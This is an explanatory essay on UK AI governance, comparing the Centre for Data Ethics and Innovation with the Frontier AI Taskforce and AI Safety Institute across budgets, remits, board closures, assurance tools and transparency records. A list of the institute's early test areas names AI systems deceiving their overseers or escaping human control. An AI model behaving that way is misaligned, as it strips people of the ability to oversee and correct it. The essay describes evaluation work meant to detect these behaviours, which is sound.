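# The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and AI Safety Institute compared

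## The Centre for Data Ethics and the Office for AI before 2023

The British government has set up two bodies to deal with the risks of artificial intelligence. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which opened in 2018, examined whether systems already in use, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, were fair and open to scrutiny. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Ministers showed which harms they put first by how they divided money and attention between the two. The Taskforce had a budget of £100 million, while the CDEI ran on £4.5 million in 2021/22. In The Record's September 2023 news report *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent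 AI advisers*, critics complained that Rishi Sunak's government was chasing headline-grabbing fears and neglecting present uses of AI, such as predicting welfare fraud. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had advised ministers on AI, told a parliamentary committee that the government's strategy seemed to centre on the Taskforce.

### A promise of a statutory adviser

The Chancellor promised money for the CDEI in the Autumn Budget of 2017, after a manifesto commitment on data ethics. In June 2018 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) asked the public how the new body should work. In DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), ministers worried, for example, that employers might use machines to reject applicants without a clear explanation, and that automated tools might reproduce old inequities in criminal justice. A new Data Protection Act dealt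 with some of these concerns, and ministers wanted the new body to keep looking for gaps. They did not want it to be another regulator, because most sectors already had one and ministers thought any new powers should go to those existing regulators.

DCMS planned the CDEI as one of three bodies. The AI Council would bring together leading figures from industry and academia. The Office for AI, a unit of civil servants under both DCMS and the business department (BEIS), would serve as the council's secretariat, coordinate AI work across government and carry out the AI Sector Deal, an investment package of about £1 billion. The CDEI would be the government's authoritative source of advice on governing data and AI.

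More than 100 organisations and individuals replied. Businesses thought the plan emphasised ethics too much and innovation too little. Charities and academics doubted that a body with close links to industry would challenge bad practice. Many respondents also wanted to know how the CDEI would differ from the Office for AI. Ministers left that question to the CDEI, which was to answer it in a strategy document by spring 2019.

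DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the government's response that November, set out terms of reference giving the CDEI three functions. It was to "analyse and anticipate" risks and opportunities by reviewing regulation for gaps, scanning for new technologies and finding out what the public thought, to agree best practice with those who used data, and to advise government where action was needed. It would begin as an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants. Ministers promised to put it on a statutory footing after this trial phase, calling that the best way to secure its credibility and accountability. They also promised to answer its substantive recommendations within six months and to lay its annual report before Parliament.

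Roger Taylor, the CDEI's first chair, told MPs on 5 February 2019 that its budget for the first twelve months was £2.5 million (transcript in House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2019). One MP understood the total to be £9 million over three years. Taylor said the CDEI would need more than that to do the work the public would expect of it, even without new powers. Its board included machine learning researchers, people from the data industry, former regulators, the Bishop of Oxford and Robert Winston, known for work on the ethics of IVF.

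The MP Darren Jones asked Taylor what the CDEI could do if, for example, the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate with an inquiry. Taylor answered that the CDEI, which could only advise, had no powers to compel the department but could tell people that it had refused. If the CDEI ever sought powers, Taylor thought it would be natural to start with a right to request information. Taylor hoped for legislation early in 2020 but did not think it urgent, saying that a statutory footing would not make "the blindest bit of difference" to how independently the board behaved. Taylor did agree that the law should secure an independent adviser's independence.

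Taylor also narrowed the remit. DCMS had asked the CDEI to respond to short-term problems and to anticipate distant ones. Taylor told the committee that the CDEI would leave very long-term issues alone and work on the short to medium term, where it saw a real risk of harm and could recommend steps that people could take immediately. This was a sensible choice with £2.5 million, but it meant that the government's main adviser on AI governance had no programme on what much more capable systems might one day do.

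### The two opening reviews

The Treasury commissioned two reviews from the CDEI in the October 2018 Budget. The review of online targeting, published in February 2020, examined the systems that choose which adverts and posts each person sees. The CDEI recommended that a regulator oversee these systems on social media, with powers to audit the algorithms, and that researchers get secure access to the platforms' data. According to the CDEI's *Two year review* (2021), the government's draft Online Safety Bill adopted the spirit of this advice. The CDEI had also urged the communications, data protection and competition regulators to coordinate, and they later set up a joint forum. This is the CDEI's own account of its influence, and it does not show that the regulators would have acted differently without the advice.

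The pandemic delayed the review of algorithmic bias until November 2020. The CDEI looked at significant decisions about individuals in recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. It interviewed companies that built or used algorithmic tools, put out an open call for evidence, met regulators and campaigners, and polled the public. It also paid the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, to study data analytics in policing, and the AI company Faculty to examine technical methods of reducing bias.

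*Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), found that human bias in past decisions was perhaps the largest cause of bias in the algorithms that learned from them. It was much less clear whether algorithms carried more or less risk of bias than the people they replaced, so the CDEI argued for examining the whole decision process and not the software alone. Banks had long experience with such tools, while police forces had very few in operation. Many organisations could not check their results for bias because they had not collected data on characteristics such as race or sex. Some wrongly believed that data protection law forbade collecting it.

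The most demanding of the 17 recommendations applied to the state. The CDEI wanted a mandatory duty of transparency for every public body whose algorithms had a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. Each body would have to publish what type of algorithm it used, how and why it used it, and what it had done to ensure fair treatment. The CDEI also asked for guidance on how the Equality Act applied to algorithms, and for minimum standards of ethical use in public contracts. It saw no need yet for a new regulator or primary legislation, but thought the law might need to be reviewed again as the use of algorithms grew.

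One of the review's three independent advisers thought this too little. In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020), published the same day as the review, the adviser traced the weakness to the terms of reference. People associate "bias" mainly with individual prejudice, the adviser argued, so a review built around the word was likely to miss how algorithms amplify historic inequality. The criticism has some force, since the CDEI had excluded other kinds of unfairness, such as arbitrary decisions, from the review's scope. But the transparency duty would have helped people detect both kinds of harm, and ministers did not adopt that recommendation as written. Instead, the CDEI and the Cabinet Office developed a template for publishing such information, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which was at first voluntary.

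### The change of remit in 2021

By July 2021 the CDEI had grown from 3 staff to 46, and its annual budget had risen from £2.5 million to £4.5 million. Its work had also changed. Its staff had helped health officials with the contact tracing app during the pandemic, and they were advising Police Scotland on governing data-driven policing and the Ministry of Defence on ethical principles for AI.

Ministers were meanwhile reconsidering the CDEI's purpose. In late 2020 they used DCMS's *UK National Data Strategy consultation* to propose that it monitor AI, work in partnerships and test possible interventions, and to ask how statutory status would help it do so. External consultants then examined the CDEI's purpose too. The minutes of its 27 January board meeting (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021) describe a survey in which outsiders rated its work highly but were unsure of its status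 and role. The consultants favoured a narrower choice of topics. Some board members argued for a statutory body, perhaps answerable to Parliament, because that would give it permanence and authority. Their own terms were about to end, and DCMS was designing the process for choosing their successors.

On 10 September 2021, the media and data minister John Whittingdale gave the CDEI "the primary role of operationalising government's data and AI policy" in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021). The CDEI would work with organisations to develop and test ways of governing data and AI, and would remove barriers to innovation. Whittingdale wrote that its existing status as an expert committee was adequate for this role, and that the government did not plan to put it on a statutory footing "at this time". The CDEI would also stop reporting to Parliament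 separately from DCMS. In a later parliamentary answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, DCMS described the CDEI as "a team of civil servants supported by an expert advisory board" and called this arrangement effective, given its role.

The reasoning is coherent, since a unit that carries out ministers' policy needs less protection from them than one that criticises it. But in 2018 the government had offered the CDEI statutory status if its trial succeeded. In 2021 it called the trial a success but also changed the CDEI's job, which removed the case for statutory status. The staff had always been civil servants, but the board, which had led the CDEI, now only supported it. Taylor had told MPs that the entire purpose of an independent adviser was to advise government, including on things it should not have done, and the new remit had no obvious place for such advice.

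In exchange, the CDEI got closer to the people who bought and ran AI systems. Its *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021) presented the change as a natural next step, because there were already plenty of ethical principles and organisations needed help applying them. The refreshed board included Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in algorithmic ethics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

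### Who did what

The Office for AI was the policy unit. Amanda Solloway, the science minister, called it the government's "central AI policy expertise" at an October 2020 hearing, recorded in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020). In the UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, ministers gave it tasks well outside ethics, including a study of how much computing power the country would need. Its largest task was a white paper on the national position on regulating AI, which the trade body techUK (2021) reported was due in early 2022. The Office for AI published it in March 2023, about a year late.

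The CDEI supplied methods, pilots and research. It contributed to the same strategy a plan for AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system works as claimed and meets set standards, for example by audit or impact assessment. The CDEI published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* that December, setting out how a market in these services might grow. In its pilots, it drafted guidance on hiring tools with a recruiters' trade body and worked with the government's self-driving vehicle team on building ethical checks into future rules.

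The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also studied public opinion more closely than the Office for AI did. Its *Supporting new approaches to enable trustworthy data sharing and improve data access* (2021) describes a team that ran surveys and focus groups, and a network for data policy officials across Whitehall to work together on public attitudes.

The two units' work overlapped on regulation. DCMS had made the CDEI the authoritative adviser on AI governance in 2018, but in 2021 the Office for AI was writing the government's position on AI governance, and CDEI staff were helping with the wider strategy. Assurance was the CDEI's field, but the Office for AI's white paper was to explain the place of assurance in regulation. Both units also worked on guidance for public bodies. The Office for AI had helped write a general guide to using AI in the public sector, and the CDEI was preparing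 advice for councils on data analytics in children's social care.

Ministers told the Lords that spreading the work around was a strength as long as people talked to each other, but the peers were less sure. In *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report*, the UK Parliament's December 2020 announcement, they welcomed the range of advisory bodies but asked for "more and better coordination", starting at the top.

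### Ministers lose interest

A former senior CDEI official later told The Record that both units had been losing ministers' attention. The official said that by the time the CDEI was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". The Office for AI was struggling too, according to the official, with its white papers "delayed and delayed and delayed". The official is anonymous and may have had grievances, but the late white paper supports part of this account. It was overdue well before the government announced the Taskforce in April 2023.

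Earlier evidence is more favourable to ministers. The Secretary of State attended the January 2021 board meeting and praised the CDEI's work, and the October minutes (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021) show a new minister, Julia Lopez, doing much the same. But at the October meeting, staff listed raising the CDEI's profile across Whitehall among their aims. If ministers' interest did fade, it was probably during the political turnover of 2022, when the country had three prime ministers.

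In January 2023 the CDEI was still part of DCMS. In *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board*, its departing interim chair described programmes on assurance, algorithmic transparency and responsible access to data, and hoped for more work with private companies (Dunn, 2023). In February Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from the digital side of DCMS and the science and technology side of BEIS. The CDEI moved to DSIT, as did the Office for AI, which had previously reported to both DCMS and BEIS.

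## The Frontier AI Taskforce arrives, April 2023 to February 2024

On 24 April 2023 Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state at the new DSIT, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is an AI system trained on a huge body of text, images or other data so that people can use it for many tasks. The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the government's press release for the launch, described a mainly economic programme. The Taskforce would invest in infrastructure for foundation models and in public service procurement, build "sovereign" British capability and encourage businesses to adopt the technology. Ministers expected the first public-service pilots to start within six months. They also wanted the models to be safe, largely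 because businesses and the public would not otherwise trust them enough to use them.

Sunak and Donelan modelled the new team on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. The new team's chair would report directly to them and could make decisions quickly.

### From foundation models to frontier risk

In June ministers appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. Earlier in 2023 he had called in the FT's magazine for a slowdown in "the race to God-like AI" and predicted, as The Record noted, that it would probably take a catastrophe to wake governments up. The job was unpaid, and he agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Sunak was to host a global AI safety summit later in the year, and the government's 18 June announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead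 UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus for the months before it.

On 7 September the government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth explained why in the Taskforce's first progress report (2023). A system approaching human skill at writing software could make cyberattacks more dangerous, and one that got better at modelling biology could do the same for biological threats. Hogarth wrote that a neutral third party had to test for such abilities, or the companies would be "marking their own homework".

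Three of the seven members of the Taskforce's first advisory board worked in national security: the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence and defence, and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The others were Matt Clifford, who was preparing the summit for Sunak, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP. Most of the Taskforce's partner organisations worked on cybersecurity or catastrophic risk. One exception was the Collective Intelligence Project, whose founders were to help the Taskforce design tests of AI's social effects.

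Hogarth argued the case at more length on 12 September, at the first hearing of a House of Lords inquiry into LLMs. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records him telling peers that leading researchers had left universities for companies over the previous decade, and that these companies now understood the most capable systems far better than any government did. OpenAI had made an earnest effort to test GPT-4 before releasing it, but he did not think the public could keep relying on such efforts. The state employed people who had spent their careers guarding against cyber and biological attacks, but until then nobody had connected them with AI developers. Hogarth was spending the money mainly on hiring researchers who could help make that connection.

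Baroness Harding objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She pointed out that Mary Warnock, whose report had shaped British law on embryo research, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Hogarth, who had been in the job for eleven weeks, asked for patience and called the order of work "a sequencing challenge". He said the Taskforce would take the security risks first, because neglecting them could do the most harm, and build up its other work in parallel. He added that security failures also hurt ordinary people, as when the WannaCry attack disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts.

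A week after the hearing, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers still officially listed the April aims of public-sector uses and national AI capability among the Taskforce's tasks.

### The CDEI's share of the work

The published minutes of two CDEI advisory board meetings are the best evidence of how the CDEI and the Taskforce worked together. On 20 June, two days after Hogarth's appointment, CDEI staff told the board that they were helping the Taskforce scope possible pilots in the public sector. This was familiar work for the CDEI and matched the programme ministers had announced in April. Officials from the Office for AI presented the regulation white paper at the same meeting. Board members discussed red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, and suggested that staff explore how privacy-enhancing technologies might work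 with foundation models.

By the next meeting, on 5 September, the CDEI had several more jobs because of ministers' interest in AI safety. Its staff were helping to prepare the summit and leading the government's response to the Lords inquiry into LLMs. That response was presumably the government's written evidence, since the committee was taking submissions from July to September, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. CDEI staff were also designing the Manchester Prize, a £1 million annual award for AI, and working on AI skills and the reply to a review of the country's computing needs.

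The board asked what "AI safety" meant, since the phrase was ambiguous and the summit would need a clear definition. Staff said that, for the Taskforce and the summit, it meant "long-term frontier risks concerning AI". By that definition, most of the CDEI's work since 2018 was not about AI safety. A hiring tool that marks down women, or a policing tool that sends officers back to the same streets, already causes harm without a frontier model.

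Board members also worried that the "AI Summit and Taskforce surge" might leave too few staff on algorithmic transparency, where they wanted to keep up momentum. They had no figures for how many staff had moved, and the CDEI's own programmes continued. Staff were about to open the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition for ways of reducing bias in AI systems, and were developing two new assurance tools. But the CDEI's 2021 remit was to carry out ministers' policy, so it had little ground to refuse when that policy turned to frontier AI.

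John Whittingdale, who as a minister in 2021 had ended the plan to put the CDEI on a statutory footing, joined the last part of the meeting, which was the board's final one. The board told him that the framing of the summit might divide people who worked on AI. It also asked how the department would keep supporting the CDEI "amidst competing priorities on AI". His only reply in the minutes was to thank the members for their feedback and work.

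### Two advisory boards close

Ministers had already closed the AI Council, the Office for AI's counterpart to the CDEI's board. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained in a notice that July, *AI Council*, that members' terms were ending and that a wider group of expert advisers would take over, complementing the Taskforce. Some people inferred that the council had failed to warn ministers about LLMs. Wendy Hall, a former member, told the Lords that the council had written to the relevant minister about them in 2022. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, later agreed that the inference was wrong.

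The CDEI's board closed on 9 September, two days after the government named the Taskforce's board. DSIT did not announce the closure, and it updated the board's web page without alerting subscribers. One member, quoted anonymously in Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*, said they learned of the decision in August and that there had certainly been an option to continue. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and the board's interim chair, told The Record of "strong suspicions" about the closure and said that nobody had discussed it with the chair beforehand.

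The official reason, which Camrose gave in a written answer to the UK Parliament in October, was that the members' fixed terms had ended and the CDEI would now draw on a broader pool of expertise from across DSIT. In November he also argued that a board that met every quarter slowed officials down because they were always preparing for one meeting or responding to the last, whereas they could consult a pool of experts whenever they needed to.

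The expired terms explain why those members left, but not why DCMS didn't recruit a new board, as it had when the previous board's terms ended in 2021. A pool of experts may be quick to consult, but it is a weaker check than a board. Ministers appointed the board's members through the public appointments process, and the board published its minutes, which is how anyone outside government knows that members objected to the Taskforce surge. An expert officials call for advice on one project has no regular occasion to object to the department's priorities, and if they do object, there is no public record of it.

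Board members were warmer in public about the CDEI itself. In *Championing responsible innovation*, a farewell post on the CDEI's blog dated 26 September 2023, the law professor Marion Oswald praised the centre's staff for getting into the "nitty-gritty" and hoped the centre would keep its distinct identity despite "the disbanding of the Advisory Board". Oswald also wrote that the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard deserved to be much better known in the public sector.

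### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

Sunak announced on 26 October that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and 28 countries and the EU agreed a declaration on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. On the summit's second day, the government turned the Taskforce into AISI, keeping Hogarth as chair and the same advisory board. The United States and Singapore agreed to work with AISI on testing.

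AISI's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), gave it a mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to evaluate advanced systems, conduct and support basic safety research, and share information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. Donelan (2023) stressed in a letter to the Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, that AISI was not a regulator and would work with existing bodies to avoid duplicating them. It would not certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release one.

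This remit was wider than the definition of safety that CDEI staff had given their board in September. DSIT named four areas for early tests:

- uses that could help an attacker, for example in cybercrime or the making of biological weapons
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, invasion of privacy and harm to democracy
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving the people who oversee it

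DSIT wrote that AISI would build on the CDEI's existing work when studying effects on society. In the UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers also promised to explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control. Bias stayed in the remit until February 2025, when ministers renamed the institute and focused it on extreme risks (Bloomberg Law, *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance*, 2025).

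DSIT kept two of the Taskforce's jobs as ordinary policy functions: finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening national AI capability. Both had been central to the April announcement, and the CDEI had been more directly involved in the first than in any other part of the Taskforce's work. AISI took the research team and the safety work. After that, AISI and the CDEI had less reason to work together day to day, unless AISI seriously pursued the tests of social effects.

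DSIT promised AISI the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding each year until the end of the decade, as long as AISI could show that it still needed the money. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 28 November, Camrose put this at about £65 million a year and £400 million in total. The annual sum is more than fourteen times what the CDEI had in 2021/22.

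Harding wanted to compare AISI's funding with that of the central AI risk function, a new DSIT team that monitored all kinds of AI risk for the government and its regulators. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official in charge of AI regulation, did not know the team's budget and offered to write. The committee later asked for the figures by letter and, according to its chair, received no further information. Camrose placed both the CDEI and the risk function among the bodies supporting the regulators, and said that AISI had "more of a leadership role".

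At the same hearing, the Bishop of Leeds asked what had happened to ethics now that the CDEI's board was gone. Camrose did not know whether AISI employed any ethicists. Sam Cannicott, a DSIT official, said that AISI's work on societal harms would need them, and that Rumman Chowdhury, a member of the CDEI's old board, had joined AISI's board. So some of the CDEI's expertise moved to AISI through individuals rather than through a programme.

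### The dispute over present and future harms

Members of the CDEI's board were among the sharpest critics of the new priorities. One told The Record that the Taskforce was concentrating on generative AI and on longer-term security issues "that they have yet to really define", while the CDEI had worked on tools that people were already using. The member who spoke to Computer Weekly suspected a political motive. This member said it was easy to focus on existential risks because doing so "avoids having to consider the detail of what is happening now". Examining current uses would include the government's own use of AI to carry out its policies, which the member said could raise "tricky issues".

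Lawrence's criticism was more practical. Lawrence told The Record that talk of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system at least as capable as people in every area, was misleading because even someone who expected such a system still had to decide what to regulate now. At the September hearing, sitting beside Hogarth, Lawrence supported the idea of a team with backing from the top of government but doubted its design. Lawrence explained that a separate central group can absorb new technical knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it to the people who run services. Lawrence also wondered why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the security work. DSIT had earlier asked Lawrence to chair a group that suggested projects for the Taskforce, and its ideas concerned areas such as government call centres, not defence.

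Lawrence was also "a little annoyed" to hear that government lacked expertise, after seven years of advising it. And £100 million seemed to him a small sum for so much attention, when the national research funder, UKRI, spent about £7 billion a year. The government had shifted its attention to frontier safety, along with new money within a department where the CDEI's budget was tiny, but by that measure most of its research money still went elsewhere.

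The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) on 2 February 2024. The report found that the government had become "too focused on a narrow view of AI safety", in the words of *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), a summary by SCL, a society of technology lawyers. The committee wanted ministers to do more about near-term security and societal risks, but it was not simply taking the CDEI's side. It also wanted them to put much more effort into the commercial opportunities, because it feared that Britain would come to depend on foreign technology companies.

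Camrose conceded in November that ministers' emphasis had moved towards safety since the white paper, and wished they could talk about safety and innovation equally. Donelan conceded much less. DSIT rejected the committee's findings on the day they appeared, and four days later, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Donelan told peers that safety and innovation were "two sides of the same coin". Harding asked whether AISI should act first on near-term harms to society, which many witnesses had thought more serious than catastrophe. Donelan called this the wrong way to put it, and said that nobody knew when the other risks would arrive and that some might be only months away, with the next set of models. Donelan added that bias, discrimination and interference in elections were already "front and centre" in ministers' minds, and that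 AISI would examine them with the other risks.

Harding then asked whether the agencies that dealt with existing harms, such as terrorism and disinformation, had received more money because of AI. Donelan mentioned £10 million to improve regulators' skills, and Harding replied that this "sounded like no."

The critics had the stronger argument about priorities. Ministers had promised AISI £400 million, could point to only £10 million for all the regulators together, and had closed the one board that regularly advised them on AI in everyday use. The critics' claim that ministers were avoiding awkward questions was much less convincing, because it rests on one anonymous member's suspicion. Hogarth was also right that companies should not be the only judges of their own models, and that only the state could test for some national security risks. Those are good reasons to have AISI, but they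 don't justify paying less attention to algorithms that councils and police forces already use, and the CDEI's small budget was hardly an obstacle to AISI.

### New names for the older units

On the day of that hearing, 6 February, the government published its response to the consultation on the white paper. In a written statement, Donelan (2024) told Parliament that DSIT would no longer use the name "Office for AI", because AI had become central to the work of the whole department. The Office's staff now belonged to an AI Policy Directorate. The change had begun by November, when Cannicott, who had spoken to the CDEI's board in June for the Office for AI, appeared before the Lords as a member of the new directorate.

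The CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA), a name Donelan said would "more accurately reflect its mission". The UK government (2024) promised that the unit would keep developing tools to give organisations confidence that their AI systems worked as expected. Ministers had asked much the same of the CDEI since 2021, but the new name no longer contained the word "ethics". Donelan also announced more than £100 million for AI research and regulation, including £80 million for nine research hubs and £9 million for a partnership with the United States on responsible AI. She did not mention any new money for the RTA in her statement.

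## Assurance and frontier testing side by side in 2024

Six days after ministers renamed it, the RTA published *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for organisations that wanted to check their AI systems. In a short passage on AISI, then three months old, the RTA treated tests of frontier models as another part of the assurance field. Both units wanted people to judge AI systems on evidence, but the RTA mostly wrote methods for others to use, while AISI ran tests itself. Assurance providers usually examine a system where it is used, such as a hiring tool in a personnel department, whereas AISI looks mainly at the general-purpose model on which a company might build such a tool.

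### How the RTA's checks worked

An organisation carrying out assurance first gathers data on how its system performs and whom it affects, then compares the results with a benchmark, such as a technical standard or a regulator's guidance. Finally, it shares the findings with the people who need them, perhaps in a public report. The RTA warned that no single technique was enough, and that a high-risk use needed more checks than a low-risk one.

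An impact assessment comes early and depends heavily on judgement. In the RTA's example, a waste company fills in a detailed questionnaire about fairness, transparency and the environment before it installs an AI sorting system, and publishes its answers with its plans for reducing any harm. A bias audit depends more on data. The auditor agrees the scope with the company, gets access to its data and systems, and compares outcomes for different people. In the RTA's example, the auditor finds that a recruitment tool favours candidates from a certain area, which matters because an address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. In a conformity assessment, an independent body checks a product or a management system against the requirements of a standard, and may issue a certificate.

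The RTA wrote that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Two auditors who define bias differently, for example, can reach opposite verdicts on the same tool. The RTA listed international standards that could help, but acknowledged that most bias audits measured only technical or statistical notions of fairness.

In March, DSIT's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) applied these techniques to hiring, drawing on feedback from the data protection and equality regulators. In one example, an audit shows that a tool for scoring CVs may disadvantage disabled and neurodivergent applicants. The employer buys it anyway but has staff review applications from anyone who declares a disability, and the supplier promises to repeat the audit every six months. This arrangement protects only applicants willing to declare a disability to a prospective employer.

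In another example, a supplier claims that its software transcribes native English speakers with 97% accuracy. The buyer asks for a test on recordings that include non-native speakers, and the software scores 95%. The buyer expects 90% from a human transcriber, so it buys the software. But a good average can include poor results for one group. If non-native speakers spoke a tenth of the words, and the software was 97% accurate for everyone else, an overall score of 95% would mean it got only 77% of their words right. A careful buyer would ask for a separate score for each group.

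### Fairness grants and a questionnaire

The unit also paid for new methods. The CDEI had opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge in 2023 with Innovate UK, a government funding agency. UKRI's advert, *Fairness Innovation Challenge*, offered applicants a share of up to £400,000 of CDEI money. Four projects eventually received more than £465,000, according to DSIT's account of their findings, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). The programme ended in March 2025.

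The company Coefficient Systems ran the experiment closest to DSIT's hiring examples. It chose four jobs and used a language model to write eight CVs for each, almost identical except for the applicants' names, which suggested men and women from four ethnic groups. It then asked nine language models to rank the CVs, 200 times for each job. Since the qualifications barely differed, an unbiased model should have had no consistent favourites. The models showed racial and gender bias, and its direction changed with the job, so an employer could pass an audit on one vacancy and still discriminate on another. One model favoured Black candidates for a human resources job and Asian candidates for a software engineering job. It also tended to prefer women for the human resources job and men for the engineering one.

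King's College London studied a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. Using more than 10,000 patient records, the team found that the model performed worse for people with short medical histories, such as younger patients and emergency admissions. The training data also reflected gender disparities in how hospitals identified cardiac arrest. The team redesigned the model and added clinical guidelines, and clinicians at a workshop then agreed with it in about 90% of test cases. The Open University examined its own software for alerting tutors to students who might need help, and found gender and disability bias that varied between modules.

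DSIT concluded that all four projects had found some bias. This is a generous reading of the fourth, in which the Alan Turing Institute tested a model that classifies the sentiment of financial news. The team found no significant difference between text about the Global North and text about the Global South, but it did find that the model was inconsistent on real news and that adding a strongly positive statement or a large number could change its output.

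In November 2024 DSIT published a draft of AI Management Essentials, a questionnaire to help companies, especially small ones, check how they managed AI. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024) explained that the tool assessed a company's processes, not its AI products. A company with good processes could therefore do well on it and still sell a biased tool. Companies would use it voluntarily and get no certificate, although officials were considering whether to require it from firms that sold AI to the government.

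Most of the 65 responses were favourable, and an overwhelming majority thought such a requirement would encourage good practice. Some pointed out that somebody would have to audit the answers, since companies would be assessing themselves. Others feared the work would drive small suppliers away. In its response, updated in February 2026, DSIT decided not to publish the tool. It accepted that the questionnaire was too broad for companies of such different sizes and roles, and planned simpler guidance for small firms that use AI.

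### What public bodies had to disclose

A public body needs less effort to complete an ATRS record than to commission an audit, and anyone can read the result. In its guidance, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), officials divided each record into two tiers. Tier 1 is a few sentences for the general public on what the tool does and why the body uses it. Tier 2 is for readers such as journalists and campaigners, and covers:

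- who is accountable for the tool, and any outside supplier's role
- how staff use its output, and how people can appeal
- the models and data behind it, including tests of performance and bias
- the risks, and what the body has done about them

Most teams took three to five hours to write a record once they had the information.

The guidance describes a fictional council that uses an algorithm to assign secondary school places to about 3,000 children a year. The council measures whether children of different sexes and religions are equally likely to get their preferred school, and reconfigures the model if its parity score does not exceed 0.85. Officials invented that threshold for the example, and real bodies choose their own measures. A department can therefore comply with the ATRS while using an unfair tool, as long as it describes the tool honestly.

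Ministers made the ATRS mandatory for government departments in February 2024, more than three years after the CDEI had recommended a transparency duty. The UK government did not publish detailed rules until December, in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). The requirement covers departments and any of their agencies and other arm's-length bodies that serve the public or routinely deal with it. These organisations must publish a record for any tool, from the pilot stage onwards, that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect people.

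Whether a body needs to publish a record depends on how it uses the technology. Software that reads handwritten documents for an archive doesn't need a record, but the same software probably needs one if it reads application forms, because it might misread some people's handwriting and harm their chances. Officials can leave out anything they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, for example for national security reasons. In rare cases they can keep a tool's existence secret.

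The requirement does not cover councils and police forces, although policing and local government were two of the four sectors in the CDEI's bias review. Some councils have published records voluntarily. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) includes the example of a Camden Council tool that identifies tenants falling behind on rent.

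Departments were slow to adopt the standard. Computer Weekly reported that the public repository held seven records in March 2024. Only eight of the 32 organisations that answered a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied with the standard. DSIT began the mandatory roll-out that month and asked each organisation to list its tools. Later in the year, the UK government released a batch of 14 records, including one for a language model that sorts written enquiries to the Foreign Office's consular service.

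By January 2025 there were still only 33 published algorithmic transparency records. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, warned in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that slow progress on transparency and standards was putting public trust at risk. The committee asked DSIT to report within six months on how well departments were complying.

A minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) gave the number of records as over 70 in July 2025, but another on Parallel Parliament that November gave it as "over 36". The November figure was probably out of date, because a record stays in the repository, marked as retired, after a department stops using the tool. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy website, gives the latest count, 125. By then departments had met a target to publish records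 for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. The total is a large improvement on seven, but departments identified the tools themselves, and the target left out their associated public bodies.

### How AISI tests a model

AISI is not a regulator, so it relies on a company's cooperation to test a model before release. Early access gives the company time to fix any faults AISI finds. By 2026 the AI Security Institute said on its website that it tested leading systems before and after launch. It also had privileged access to how companies developed their models, and helped them make safety decisions.

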